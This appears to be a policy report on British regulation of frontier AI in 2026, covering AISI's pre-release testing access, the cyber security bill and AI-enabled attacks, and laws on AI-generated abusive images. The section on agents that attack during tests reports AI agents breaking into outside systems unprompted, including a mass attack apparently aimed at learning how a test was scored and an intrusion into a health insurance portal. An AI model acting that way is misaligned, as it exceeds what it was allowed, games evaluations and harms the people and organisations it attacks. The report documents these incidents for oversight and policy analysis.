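Complaints about access began soon after AISI was set up. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, developers agreed to let governments test models before release. In May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that AISI had been unable to test some of them. According to Computer Weekly, the committee was relying on reports by the news site Politico, which are weaker evidence than a statement from AISI would have been. The MPs called refusals a breach of the Bletchley agreement and wanted the next government to name the companies responsible and publish their reasons, according to the committee's press release on WiredGov.

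Early on, when Anthropic let the institute test a model before launch, MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called the disclosure "a rare move". By 2025 cooperation with the largest American developers had become closer, and the preview of Mythos in April 2026 was probably its high point.

Two months later the US government used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company suspended the models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026). Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, criticised the order for shutting out foreign governments just when allies were supposed to use the models for cyber defence. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so any interruption to its work was short.

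The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), which carried Toner's criticism, also reported that the European Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. Three weeks later, Narayan claimed that Britain alone had early access outside the United States. That may be strictly true, because the Commission is not a country and Narayan was speaking of three companies, but it made Britain's position sound more exclusive than it was.

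The clearest refusal came on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first. Comparable American organisations did get access, according to a Financial Times story summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* added that the model had relaxed safeguards, which would have made an independent test more valuable.

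TNW's article described this as the first time anyone had kept a major model from AISI before launch. ITPro said only that it was a first for Anthropic, which is a safer claim given what MPs reported in 2024. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. British officials thought it was aligning itself with the Trump administration, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future. Anthropic had a motive to avoid another dispute with the US government, which it had been suing in June over a Pentagon decision to label it a "supply-chain risk".

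Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Prime Minister Burnham in the Commons about the report. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By 12 October AISI was again testing the latest models.

Access can also come too late to be much use, as Maynard complained in July about the short testing period for two Anthropic models. A developer that shares a model a few days before launch has kept its promise, but the testers may have time only for their standard tasks. If so, they are least likely to find what is new about the model.

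As far as is known, none of the gaps in 2026 lasted more than a few months, but a gap of that length can cover most of a model's time at the frontier. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, followed it with Mythos 5, and released Mythos 5.1 in September.

### What developers have changed after a test

The best public example of testing that led to improvements is from 2025. Tom Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI worked with AISI and CAISI to evaluate and strengthen the companies' safeguards. The companies gave the testers deep access to their systems. Ministers say the voluntary approach should work this way.

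But both companies already wanted better safeguards, and strengthening them was probably a small burden compared with delaying a launch. So the example doesn't show what a developer would do if following AISI's advice required a large sacrifice. The decision to hold back Mythos Preview doesn't show this either, because Anthropic made it itself. There seems to be no public case of AISI objecting to a release and the developer giving way, or of a developer releasing a model over AISI's objections. Such disagreements may be rare, or they may stay private.

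The July incident is also hard to classify. It led AISI to change its methods and Anthropic to investigate its model. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but that doesn't mean Anthropic changed them because of AISI's findings.

### If AISI and a developer disagree

AISI cannot order a developer to delay a release, demand the developer's own test results or fine it for releasing a model despite its warnings. If AISI found, days before a release, that a model could take over a hospital's network without help, it would tell the developer, which might add filters or postpone the launch. If the developer thought the test unrealistic, AISI could try to persuade it and could warn ministers. The National Cyber Security Centre could tell hospitals what to repair.

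This is by design. In April 2026 Narayan described AISI's role as building an evidence base on the risks to inform government decisions. Critics object that gathering evidence does not in itself protect anyone. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a defence think tank, called for a ban on superintelligence and complained that AISI "only conducts research" and evaluates models on a voluntary basis. This criticism undervalues how much early warning can help Britain's defences, though a warning is much less useful against a model that acts against people's instructions inside a laboratory.

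AISI's strongest means of pressure is publicity, since few companies would want a government body to call their new model unsafe. But if AISI criticises a company publicly, it could lose access to that company's next model. This gives AISI a reason to word its criticism carefully or keep it private, even if nobody asks it to. The incident report shows that AISI will publish embarrassing findings, but those findings were at least as embarrassing for AISI as for Anthropic, and Anthropic cooperated with the investigation.

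Ministers see more of AISI's findings than Parliament does. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that his committee had asked in July to meet AISI and had received no confirmation until that week. AISI had then proposed a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. De Zoete did give evidence in October.

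## Whether cyber law and defences cover AI-enabled attacks

AISI's warnings protect people only if British organisations act on them before attackers do. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the main legislation meant to make them act. It would put security duties on organisations whose failure would disrupt daily life. Those duties suit the AI-enabled attacks of 2026 fairly well, because good basic security would have stopped most of them. But Parliament had not passed the bill by 30 November. The bill also leaves out government departments, such as the one attackers hit that month, and ministers have yet to settle what it will require of AI developers.

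### More attacks through old weaknesses

The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, assesses cyber threats to Britain. In 2025 it predicted that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of a cyber intrusion more effective and efficient up to 2027, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense. On 3 November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports Horne's explanation that AI had made it possible to find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, but had not created new ways to attack.

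At that point, the evidence was mostly about finding flaws. Horne noted that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attacks involved what the agency calls "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect a language model to hacking tools and let it work through an intrusion with little supervision (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Security professionals designed these frameworks to test defences, but attackers have adopted them. The NCSC was most concerned about Artex, which was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals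 and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC's two statements are consistent because the frameworks exploit old weaknesses. The attacks used no new ones, and the tools gave attackers nothing they could not already have obtained. But the frameworks are faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run in large numbers. An agent can take minutes to find a forgotten access key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. For now the frameworks are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier.

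The attackers mostly run cheap open-weight models or buy access to closed ones from illegal resellers. A frontier AI law that required testing of new models would not affect open-weight models already in circulation, although tighter checks on customers might hinder the resellers. The NCSC says that good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. On this evidence, duties on potential victims would currently do more good than duties on developers.

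That could change. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI-powered malware is likely to hit British infrastructure by 2028, and quotes Horne's complaint that the country had "got away with tech on the cheap". David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. In December the agency published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. AISI's tests add to the concern, since models that can complete a whole simulated attack will not always need a forgotten key.

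It is harder to say how many attacks involve AI. According to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, Horne attributed 200 attacks on critical infrastructure in the first five months of 2026 to hostile states, but that figure covers every method of attack. *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI-assisted attacks had surged that month. Part of the surge may be due to better recognition, because organisations recently warned about Artex will look for it, but the NCSC's account of incidents in several sectors suggests that much of the rise is real.

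### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. According to Faisal, it noticed suspicious activity on the evening of 25 November and took many of its public systems offline the next day. Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), which relies on the Guardian, dates the shutdown to 27 November and describes a deliberate attempt to gain unauthorised access.

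Payments continued, but people could not make or update claims for universal credit or disability benefits online. The department brought in 600 extra staff to answer phones. It said it had no evidence that customers' data had been lost, although some of the affected systems held personal data.

Ministers have varied in how confidently they say AI was used in the attack. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) notes that Prime Minister Burnham's wording changed within a single answer to MPs. He first said that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, and then said, "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Downing Street's announcement that day kept to the weaker wording. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that the department believed the attack was malicious and that the attackers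 had used AI.

AI was therefore probably involved, but the government has not published proof. Speed alone does not prove it, because attackers have used fast automated scripts for decades. By 1 December, the government had not named a suspect or said which agency made the assessment. It also had not explained whether AI helped human hackers or an agent carried out the intrusion by itself.

The lesson for Britain depends on how the attack was carried out. If someone used a widely available framework to exploit an old weakness, the department mainly needs to maintain its systems better. If an agent found and exploited a new flaw unaided, the attack would be a warning about what models can now do, and basic precautions might not have stopped it.

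### Agents that attack during tests

In several cases in 2026, AI agents attacked outside systems without being told to. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) links the British government's October measures to these cases, in which frontier models under test hacked governments and other organisations.

The largest known case is the July attack on Hugging Face. METR, the evaluator that investigated it, found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent got into the portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and months passed before anyone detected and disclosed the intrusion. AISI also had an accident in July, when agents in one of its tests targeted real people.

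British criminal law deals poorly with AI agents that break into computers without their developers intending it. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer without authority. A person who sends an agent to break into a hospital's computers commits that offence, just as they would by typing the commands themselves. But the prosecution must show that the defendant intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. A developer whose agent unexpectedly left its test environment could usually deny both.

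If only victims had to report incidents, the Medicare case would have gone unreported for months. The developer holds the records of what its agents did, so it is often better placed to notice an incident. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks similarly argued in October that compulsory reporting would have an impact only if organisations also monitored their agents as they ran. She added that its success would depend on which organisations it covered and how the rules defined an incident.

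### What the bill would require

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 are Britain's only current cyber security regulations that apply across several sectors, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*. They require operators of essential services, such as large energy and water companies, to manage the risks to their computer systems and report serious incidents. The bill would keep and widen this structure.

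| Organisation | 2018 regulations | The bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large operators in energy, transport, health and drinking water | Yes | Yes, with tougher duties |
| Data centres above a certain size | Not as a sector | Yes |
| Medium and large managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT | No | Yes |
| Companies that control large amounts of electricity demand remotely | No | Yes |
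| Other suppliers | No | Only if a regulator designates them as critical |
| Government departments | No | No, but ministers have promised a review |
| AI developers | Not as such | Possibly, as critical suppliers or through the AI amendment |

Ministers could also add sectors without a new Act. Existing regulators would enforce the duties in their own sectors, as they do now. The Information Commissioner, who already regulates data protection, would supervise managed service providers.

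An organisation that suffers a serious incident would have 24 hours to notify its regulator and the NCSC, and 72 hours to send a fuller report. The 2018 regulations require only one report, within 72 hours. The earlier notice would let the NCSC warn other targets sooner when an attacker runs the same framework on hundreds of them. A 24-hour deadline is still slow compared with an agent that needs only minutes to find a way in.

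The maximum fine is currently £17 million. When ministers introduced the bill, they proposed raising the limit for the most serious breaches to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For a company with a turnover of £2 billion, that would be £80 million. The fines apply to poor security or a failure to report, so an organisation that took proper precautions would not be fined simply for being hacked.

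The bill's definition of an incident also matters for AI because it covers events capable of having an adverse effect as well as those that have had one. It therefore already includes some failed attacks. Peers tried to narrow it. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a list of amendments, includes one that would have limited the definition to events likely to do harm. In another, Baroness Neville-Jones proposed removing incidents that "could have had" an impact from the definition for data centres. The peers were presumably worried that companies would send regulators too many trivial reports. But the bill applies separate tests of likelihood before an organisation has to notify anyone, so a failed attack can count as an incident without having to be reported.

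The bill has moved slowly. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025). It was still in the Commons when the parliamentary session ended, and the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 confirmed that it would continue in the next session, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). MPs were still debating new clauses on 16 June. The Lords then amended the bill, and it returned to the Commons on 24 November. On 30 November ministers were planning another amendment, so Parliament had evidently not agreed a final text. Many of the duties also need regulations before they take effect, so most organisations will not be affected until some time after the bill passes.

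### Why the DWP is outside it

That last amendment concerns the bill's most obvious omission, government services. The Prime Minister's Office announced that the amendment would commit the government to review whether the new rules should cover them. As the bill stands, the DWP would not have to report an attack like the one it suffered, although a water company would.

Ministers have relied on a separate system for the public sector. Narayan told the Commons committee on the bill in February that IT providers controlled by public authorities already had to follow the government's cyber security strategy (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The strategy is mandatory within government, but no independent regulator can fine a department for breaking it. In January 2026 the government admitted that its approach to its own security had failed over many years, and that it could not meet a target of protecting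 every government organisation from known weaknesses by 2030.

Fining departments would only move money from one public budget to another. That is a reasonable argument against fines, but it does not justify exempting departments from inspection or reporting. Written evidence published by UK Parliament proposed extending the reports that the bill already requires, which would let Parliament see how well public bodies were protected without having a regulator supervise them. This could be a minimum for the review, but if Parliament learned that a department's defences were poor, nobody outside government could order repairs.

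### The AI amendment of 19 October

The opposition first suggested using the bill to learn about AI failures. On 5 February Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman on technology, proposed that incident reports should say whether an autonomous or adaptive AI system had failed in a way new to the sector. The duty would have applied even if someone had prevented the damage, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). By October the government was also considering near-miss reports.

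The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The same package would allow information to be shared abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This limit may reassure American developers about where their secrets would go.

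Smith reads the amendment as a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere. According to Smith, if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. Smith argues that this would let the British state regulate AI itself for the first time, with very little democratic scrutiny.

The government has described much narrower aims. The Cabinet Office said in October that it wanted to protect hospitals and utilities from emerging AI risks, including systems that evade human oversight. It promised to work out the measures with MPs and peers, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". That phrase suggests the main duties would fall on essential services, and developers would be covered only where a service depended on them.

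Both accounts can be right, because Smith describes how far the power could stretch and ministers describe how they want to use it. Regulations will decide which AI incidents an organisation must report and what ministers can demand from a developer. Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations but cannot amend them, so Smith's worry about scrutiny is justified even if ministers intend to use the power modestly. That worry was too pessimistic in one respect, since MPs had another chance to consider the Lords' changes in November.

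The claim that the bill would regulate AI companies in general is less convincing. A critical supplier is one whose failure could seriously disrupt the services that depend on it. A closed model that runs an electricity company's control room might qualify, but a chatbot that drafts its press releases should not. Open-weight models are harder to classify because the developer may not know that the electricity company has downloaded the model and may have no continuing relationship with the company. Smith thinks such a developer could still be covered. If so, the regulator would be asking for tests from a developer that could no longer change the copy the electricity company was using.

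More importantly, the critical-supplier route covers models that essential services use, and attackers usually use different ones. If criminals run Artex on an open-weight model to attack a water company, the power would apply to the model's developer only if an essential service also depended on that model. Even a broad version of the amendment would therefore be poorly suited to the kind of attack that the NCSC described in November. It would work better for an agent that goes wrong inside a hospital or power company, and perhaps for a developer whose faulty model has spread through several services. It is also unclear whether Britain could make a foreign developer comply.

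The amendment also does much less than some campaigners want. According to Computer Weekly, Alex Sobel and ControlAI backed a "kill switch" that would let ministers shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to life, essential services or national security. Sobel's proposal was meant to stop an incident in progress, while the government's clause is mostly about preventing incidents and learning from them. A kill switch could be valuable if the dangerous system were running in Britain, but switching off a British data centre would do little about an agent running in Texas and might cut off hospitals that relied on the same data centre.

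Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, wrote on 4 September that ministers were exploring separate powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. Such powers could deal with a dangerous model even if no essential service used it, which the bill mostly cannot do. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published a consultation on them. The consultation promised with the October amendment covers regulations under the cyber bill, and ministers have not treated it as a replacement.

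### An attack on a hospital supplier

A criminal gang could download an open-weight model, connect it to a hacking framework and use it to attack hundreds of health companies overnight. One target might be a company with 40 employees whose software lets several NHS hospitals order blood tests and receive the results. An AI agent could find a password that one of the company's engineers left in public code two years earlier. By morning the gang could have encrypted the records and demanded a ransom, and the hospitals would be postponing operations. Much of this has happened without AI. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a pathology company, made London hospitals postpone thousands of appointments.

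The 2018 regulations apply to the hospitals, which have to manage risks to their services and report a serious disruption within 72 hours. They do not apply to the company, but data protection law requires it to keep patients' data secure and to tell the hospitals promptly about a breach. The hospitals may also be able to sue it under their contracts. The gang has committed several crimes, but the police can do little if its members live in a country that will not hand them over.

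Under the bill, the hospitals would have to send their first report within 24 hours. That would help the NCSC warn the gang's other targets, some of which might still have time to change their passwords. With 40 employees, the company is too small for the rules on managed service providers, which concentrate on medium and large businesses. It would come under the bill only if a regulator had already designated it as a critical supplier, and for that, someone in the health sector would have had to notice before the attack that several hospitals depended on it.

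Even then, the company's duties would depend on later regulations. The written evidence to Parliament criticised the bill for allowing regulators to designate critical suppliers without setting baseline duties for them. A duty to search for exposed passwords would probably have stopped the attack at the start, but if the regulations required only prompt reporting, the hospitals would still have to postpone operations.

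None of these rules would apply to the developer of the gang's model. It did not supply the hospitals or the company, and it could not recall the model. The AI amendment might help the government to find out afterwards how the gang had used the model and to warn others.

The result could be different if no gang were involved. Suppose the company used an American developer's closed model as an agent to maintain its software, and the agent used a hospital's login details to try to repair a fault, then deleted the test records. The hospitals would make the same report, but the developer would now be part of the supply chain and could fix the model for every customer at once. On Smith's reading, ministers might be able to make the developer test the model and explain the failure. They would still have to show that the developer was close enough to the hospitals to count, since it supplied the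 company rather than the hospitals directly. If a nurse had stopped the agent before it deleted anything, this would be the sort of near miss that the October announcement was meant to cover.

A separate document, the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, covers the company's own choice of AI. DSIT published it in January 2025, and it sets out 13 principles for securing an AI system from design to retirement. Under these, developers and the businesses that use their systems should assess threats, limit what a system can access, test it before release and monitor its behaviour. A company that followed the code would probably not have let an agent use hospital logins freely. But the code is voluntary, and it is mainly about protecting AI systems from attackers, such as people who tamper with training data or hide instructions in a document that a model will read. It contains little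 about attackers who use AI.

### Defences, a response team and the money

While the bill waits, the government has been using AI to repair its own systems. Narayan told Parliament that two pilot programmes had found and addressed 1,352 weaknesses in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. This work deals with the problem Horne described, although the count does not measure how serious the weaknesses were or how many remain. Muncaster adds that a central monitoring service has cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who can find a flaw in minutes still has more than a week to use it.

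Defenders need access to good models for this work, so ministers who fear losing that access have some reason to. Smith gives the example of a flaw in PHP that researchers found in October with OpenAI's tools. Experts estimate that 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language.

The planned response team for incidents involving agents is at an earlier stage. In October, Narayan promised a "specialist capability" for them, but the government had only begun to plan it. The NCSC, AISI and the culture department are working on it together. The Cabinet Office said a separate team was needed because such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. A useful team would need people able to trace what an agent had done and a contact at every large developer who could shut an agent down at night. The team would depend on developers' goodwill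 for those contacts, unless the regulations under the cyber bill required developers to help.

The £500 million from the Budget and the £200 million from the last Spending Review come to £700 million, which pays for tests of frontier AI as well as cyber security. The £120 million that the Treasury promised AISI in October was also partly for testing and may be included in the £500 million, so a total of £820 million could count the same money twice. Downing Street did not say how it would divide the £700 million or over how many years it would spend it.

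Burnham ordered more reviews after the attack on the DWP. One is an urgent investigation of its cause, although Martin found it unclear how this would differ from the usual procedure after a cyber incident. Experts are also to draw lessons from it for the rest of government, and the cabinet secretary is to arrange a rapid review of every department's defences.

The National Cyber Action Plan, which the government has delayed several times, is due on 9 December. It is meant to protect the wider economy from hostile states and criminals, and Narayan has said it will include a call to action for every organisation and business. Most British businesses, including many small suppliers to hospitals, will remain outside the cyber bill and will not have to act on that call.

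## Whether content laws reach the models that make abusive material

Unlike cyber law, which puts most of its duties on possible victims, the law on abusive content puts duties on the services that spread it and punishes the people who create or share it. In 2026 Parliament extended the criminal law to the makers of some AI tools. British law now covers most of what an abuser can do with a model, but it rarely covers the foundation model itself. The main exceptions are models made or adapted for abuse and, if ministers carry out their latest plan, models that companies offer as online services.

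### What the Online Safety Act covers

When ministers introduced the online safety bill in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT launched, they mostly had social networks in mind. In a statement on 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained that the resulting Act broadly regulates services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. The Act therefore covers a chatbot built into a social network, and one that searches several websites to answer a question. A chatbot that produces pornography must have effective age checks to keep children out, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*.

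A chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets people talk only to the chatbot, does not search more than one website or database, and cannot generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is covered, much of its output may not be. For example, the Act generally applies to a picture the chatbot generates without searching the internet only if the picture is pornographic or the user can share it with the chatbot's other users.

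This gap affects many people. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (November 2026) found that two thirds of adults used chatbots and that both children and adults were turning to them for companionship, though these figures measure use rather than harm.

Covered platforms must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing the worst of it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added a deadline for intimate images, effective 29 June. Platforms and search services need systems designed to take down such an image within 48 hours of a report from the person it shows or someone acting for them. They must also remove any copies they identify. According to the *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, ministers must designate a registry, such as the Revenge Porn Helpline, to give internet companies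 information about these images.

Ofcom has also been tightening its own rules. In September, it warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026). New rules on child sexual abuse material followed on 16 November (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

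These duties apply to images made by any model, including open-weight models, but only once somebody shares the image. The 48-hour rule also depends on the victim finding out that the image has been shared, and people can copy it many times in two days.

### Grok and the limits of Ofcom's powers

In late 2025 users of the social network X discovered that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs if asked. The pictures were realistic, some showed children, and they spread widely on X, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.

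Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether X had done enough to assess and reduce the risk of such images spreading, and to take them down quickly. On the day the investigation opened, the technology secretary announced that creating or requesting a fake intimate image would become a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, according to Hanson and Levitt (2026), *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*. Platforms have to work to prevent priority offences as well as respond to reports of them.

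X first restricted the image tools of the Grok account on X to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. That may have made abusers easier to identify, but it did not stop subscribers from using the tools to undress people in images. X later blocked Grok from editing images of real people and, in some locations, from generating images of people in underwear or bikinis, according to the news aggregator Briefly's *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix*.

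People could also use Grok outside X, through xAI's standalone service. Ofcom said on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. The model could make the same image in either place, but Ofcom could act only where users could share it. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography.

On the same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened an investigation into X and xAI that was wider in one respect. It covered how the companies had developed Grok as well as how they used it, including whether they had built in suitable safeguards. Data protection law applies here because the images use real people's personal data, so it would be less useful against a model that generates images of people who do not exist.

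Ofcom is still investigating X, but on 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had discovered that accounts without an age check could sometimes see pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom dropped the child safety part of the case without making any findings. It promised another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

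Ofcom may first have to decide whether X's duties cover pictures posted by the Grok account. A platform's duties concern content from its users, but that account belongs to the company. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* argues that posts from an account the provider controls are not user-generated, whether a chatbot or a person writes them. X's duties clearly applied to any of Grok's pictures that a user reposted, but X might have a defence if only Grok had posted the picture.

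The AI minister later took credit for standing up to Musk. X did change Grok before Ofcom reached a decision. But the European Commission was also investigating, and the publicity was terrible, so it's hard to say how much of the change was due to British law.

### Closing the chatbot gap

In February Prime Minister Keir Starmer said, "Today we are closing loopholes that put children at risk." Hanna Ziady of CNN reported that the government would amend the Crime and Policing Bill so that chatbot providers must protect users from illegal content or face fines.

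The House of Lords wanted to go further, and voted on 18 March to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. Extending the Act is probably the better approach for a general-purpose chatbot, because no developer can predict everything it will produce. A regulator can consider whether the developer took sensible precautions, whereas a broadly drafted crime might catch careful companies as well as reckless ones.

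The bill became law on 29 April, but it did not close the gap by itself. It gave ministers a power to amend the Online Safety Act to deal with "illegal AI-generated content" and the use of AI services, as Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reported criticism of how broad this power was, since ministers could use it to rewrite any provision of the Act. Ministers have not acted quickly, although such a broad power can be quick to use.

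On 8 December 2026, ten months after Starmer's announcement, the government opened a consultation on how to close the gap (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026)). The proposals cover standalone chatbots, media generators and coding tools, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). The consultation runs until late January 2027, and ministers will then have to write the regulations. The Act still doesn't cover standalone chatbots that fall outside its three categories.

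The change would bring content law closer to the models than anything Britain has done so far. Companies that run popular chatbots often trained the models themselves, so a duty to prevent illegal output could lead them to retrain the models or add filters. But Osborne Clarke describes the "AI services" in the new power as internet services. A model that someone has downloaded is a file on their computer, so the change would not affect it.

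### Offences by users and toolmakers

Making or possessing a realistic AI image of child sexual abuse is a crime under a law that Parliament extended to "pseudo-photographs" in 1994, long before image generators existed. The law on fake nudes of adults is much newer. Sharing one without consent became a specific offence in January 2024. Creating or requesting one became an offence only on 6 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act. Parliament had adopted that Act in June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter into force*. The offence had therefore been enacted but was not yet in force when Grok began digitally undressing people in the winter of 2025–26.

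Those offences apply to individuals, and the government did not originally plan to make the models illegal (Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026)). The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that, across AI law, responsibility does not fall on the companies that build the systems. The Crime and Policing Act partly changed this by adding two offences about tools.

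| Conduct | Fake intimate image of an adult, without consent | Child sexual abuse image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making or adapting a tool for it | Crime since 29 June 2026 | New offence, not in force on 25 August 2026 |
| Supplying the tool | Crime since 29 June 2026 | New offence, not in force on 25 August 2026 |
| Possessing the tool | No offence | New offence, not in force on 25 August 2026 |
| Creating an image | Crime since 6 February 2026 | Crime |
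| Possessing an image | No general offence | Crime |
| Sharing an image | Crime since January 2024 | Crime |

The first of the new offences concerns nudification tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. It is a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing", including a program or an online service, for use in generating fake intimate images. A thing is covered if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was for that use. The maximum sentence is three years. Managers who consent to their company's offence, or knowingly ignore it, are also guilty.

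An app that advertises undressing would almost certainly fail this test. A foundation model that can edit all kinds of photographs would probably pass, because a reasonable person would not think its developer had made it for fake nudes. The hardest case would be a developer that knew many users were undressing people with its model and did nothing. A prosecutor could argue that those circumstances had changed the purpose for which the developer was supplying the model. The developer would then need to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images. This defence gives companies a reason to install filters and record how well they work.

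The other offence covers image generators made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. It would apply to possessing, making or supplying them, with a maximum of five years in prison. A Home Office factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), said in May that the offence was needed because people had optimised models to produce extremely realistic abuse images, often with the faces of real children, and the models themselves were still legal.

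The Act let ministers choose when this offence takes effect, and as of 25 August they had not done so. British law therefore punished people who made tools for undressing adults in images, but had no equivalent offence in force for tools that produced child abuse images. The gap has a limited effect because anyone who used such a tool would commit a serious crime with every image, but it makes it harder to prosecute someone who builds the model and lets others use it.

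### Testing a model without breaking the law

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds child abuse material and has it taken down, removed 426 pieces of AI-generated material from the web between January and October 2025. That was about twice as many as a year earlier, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Images of children aged two or younger rose from five in 2024 to 92 in 2025.

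The IWF's analysts check material that members of the public report or that they find themselves, so these numbers depend partly on where they look. In 2023 they examined a single dark web forum, where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in one month, and judged nearly 3,000 criminal. Neither count includes images that people make and keep at home. The doubling is good evidence that the problem is growing, but the figure of 426 is little help in estimating its size.

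Developers could reduce the problem by checking before release whether a model will produce child abuse images. However, if a tester asked for one and the model complied, the tester would have created an illegal image, and the law could hold the developer liable for making and possessing it even in a safety test, as PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) explained. Developers could test related abilities, such as whether a model would generate adult nudes, but they could not confirm without legal risk that a safeguard blocked the requests it was meant to stop.

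In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers, such as developers and child protection charities, try to make a model produce illegal images. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said this would help make AI systems "safe at the source", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The plan also covered extreme pornography and intimate images of adults (Hanson (2025), *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

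Since 29 June 2026, ministers have had the power to create this defence by regulation. They can authorise particular testers, set conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission. They do not seem to have used the power yet. The only regulations listed in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 Work packages before Parliament*, which date from October, concern reports of intimate images. Waiting for the defence may be one reason for the delay with the offence on child abuse image generators, because a tester who possessed such a model would need the defence as soon as the offence took effect.

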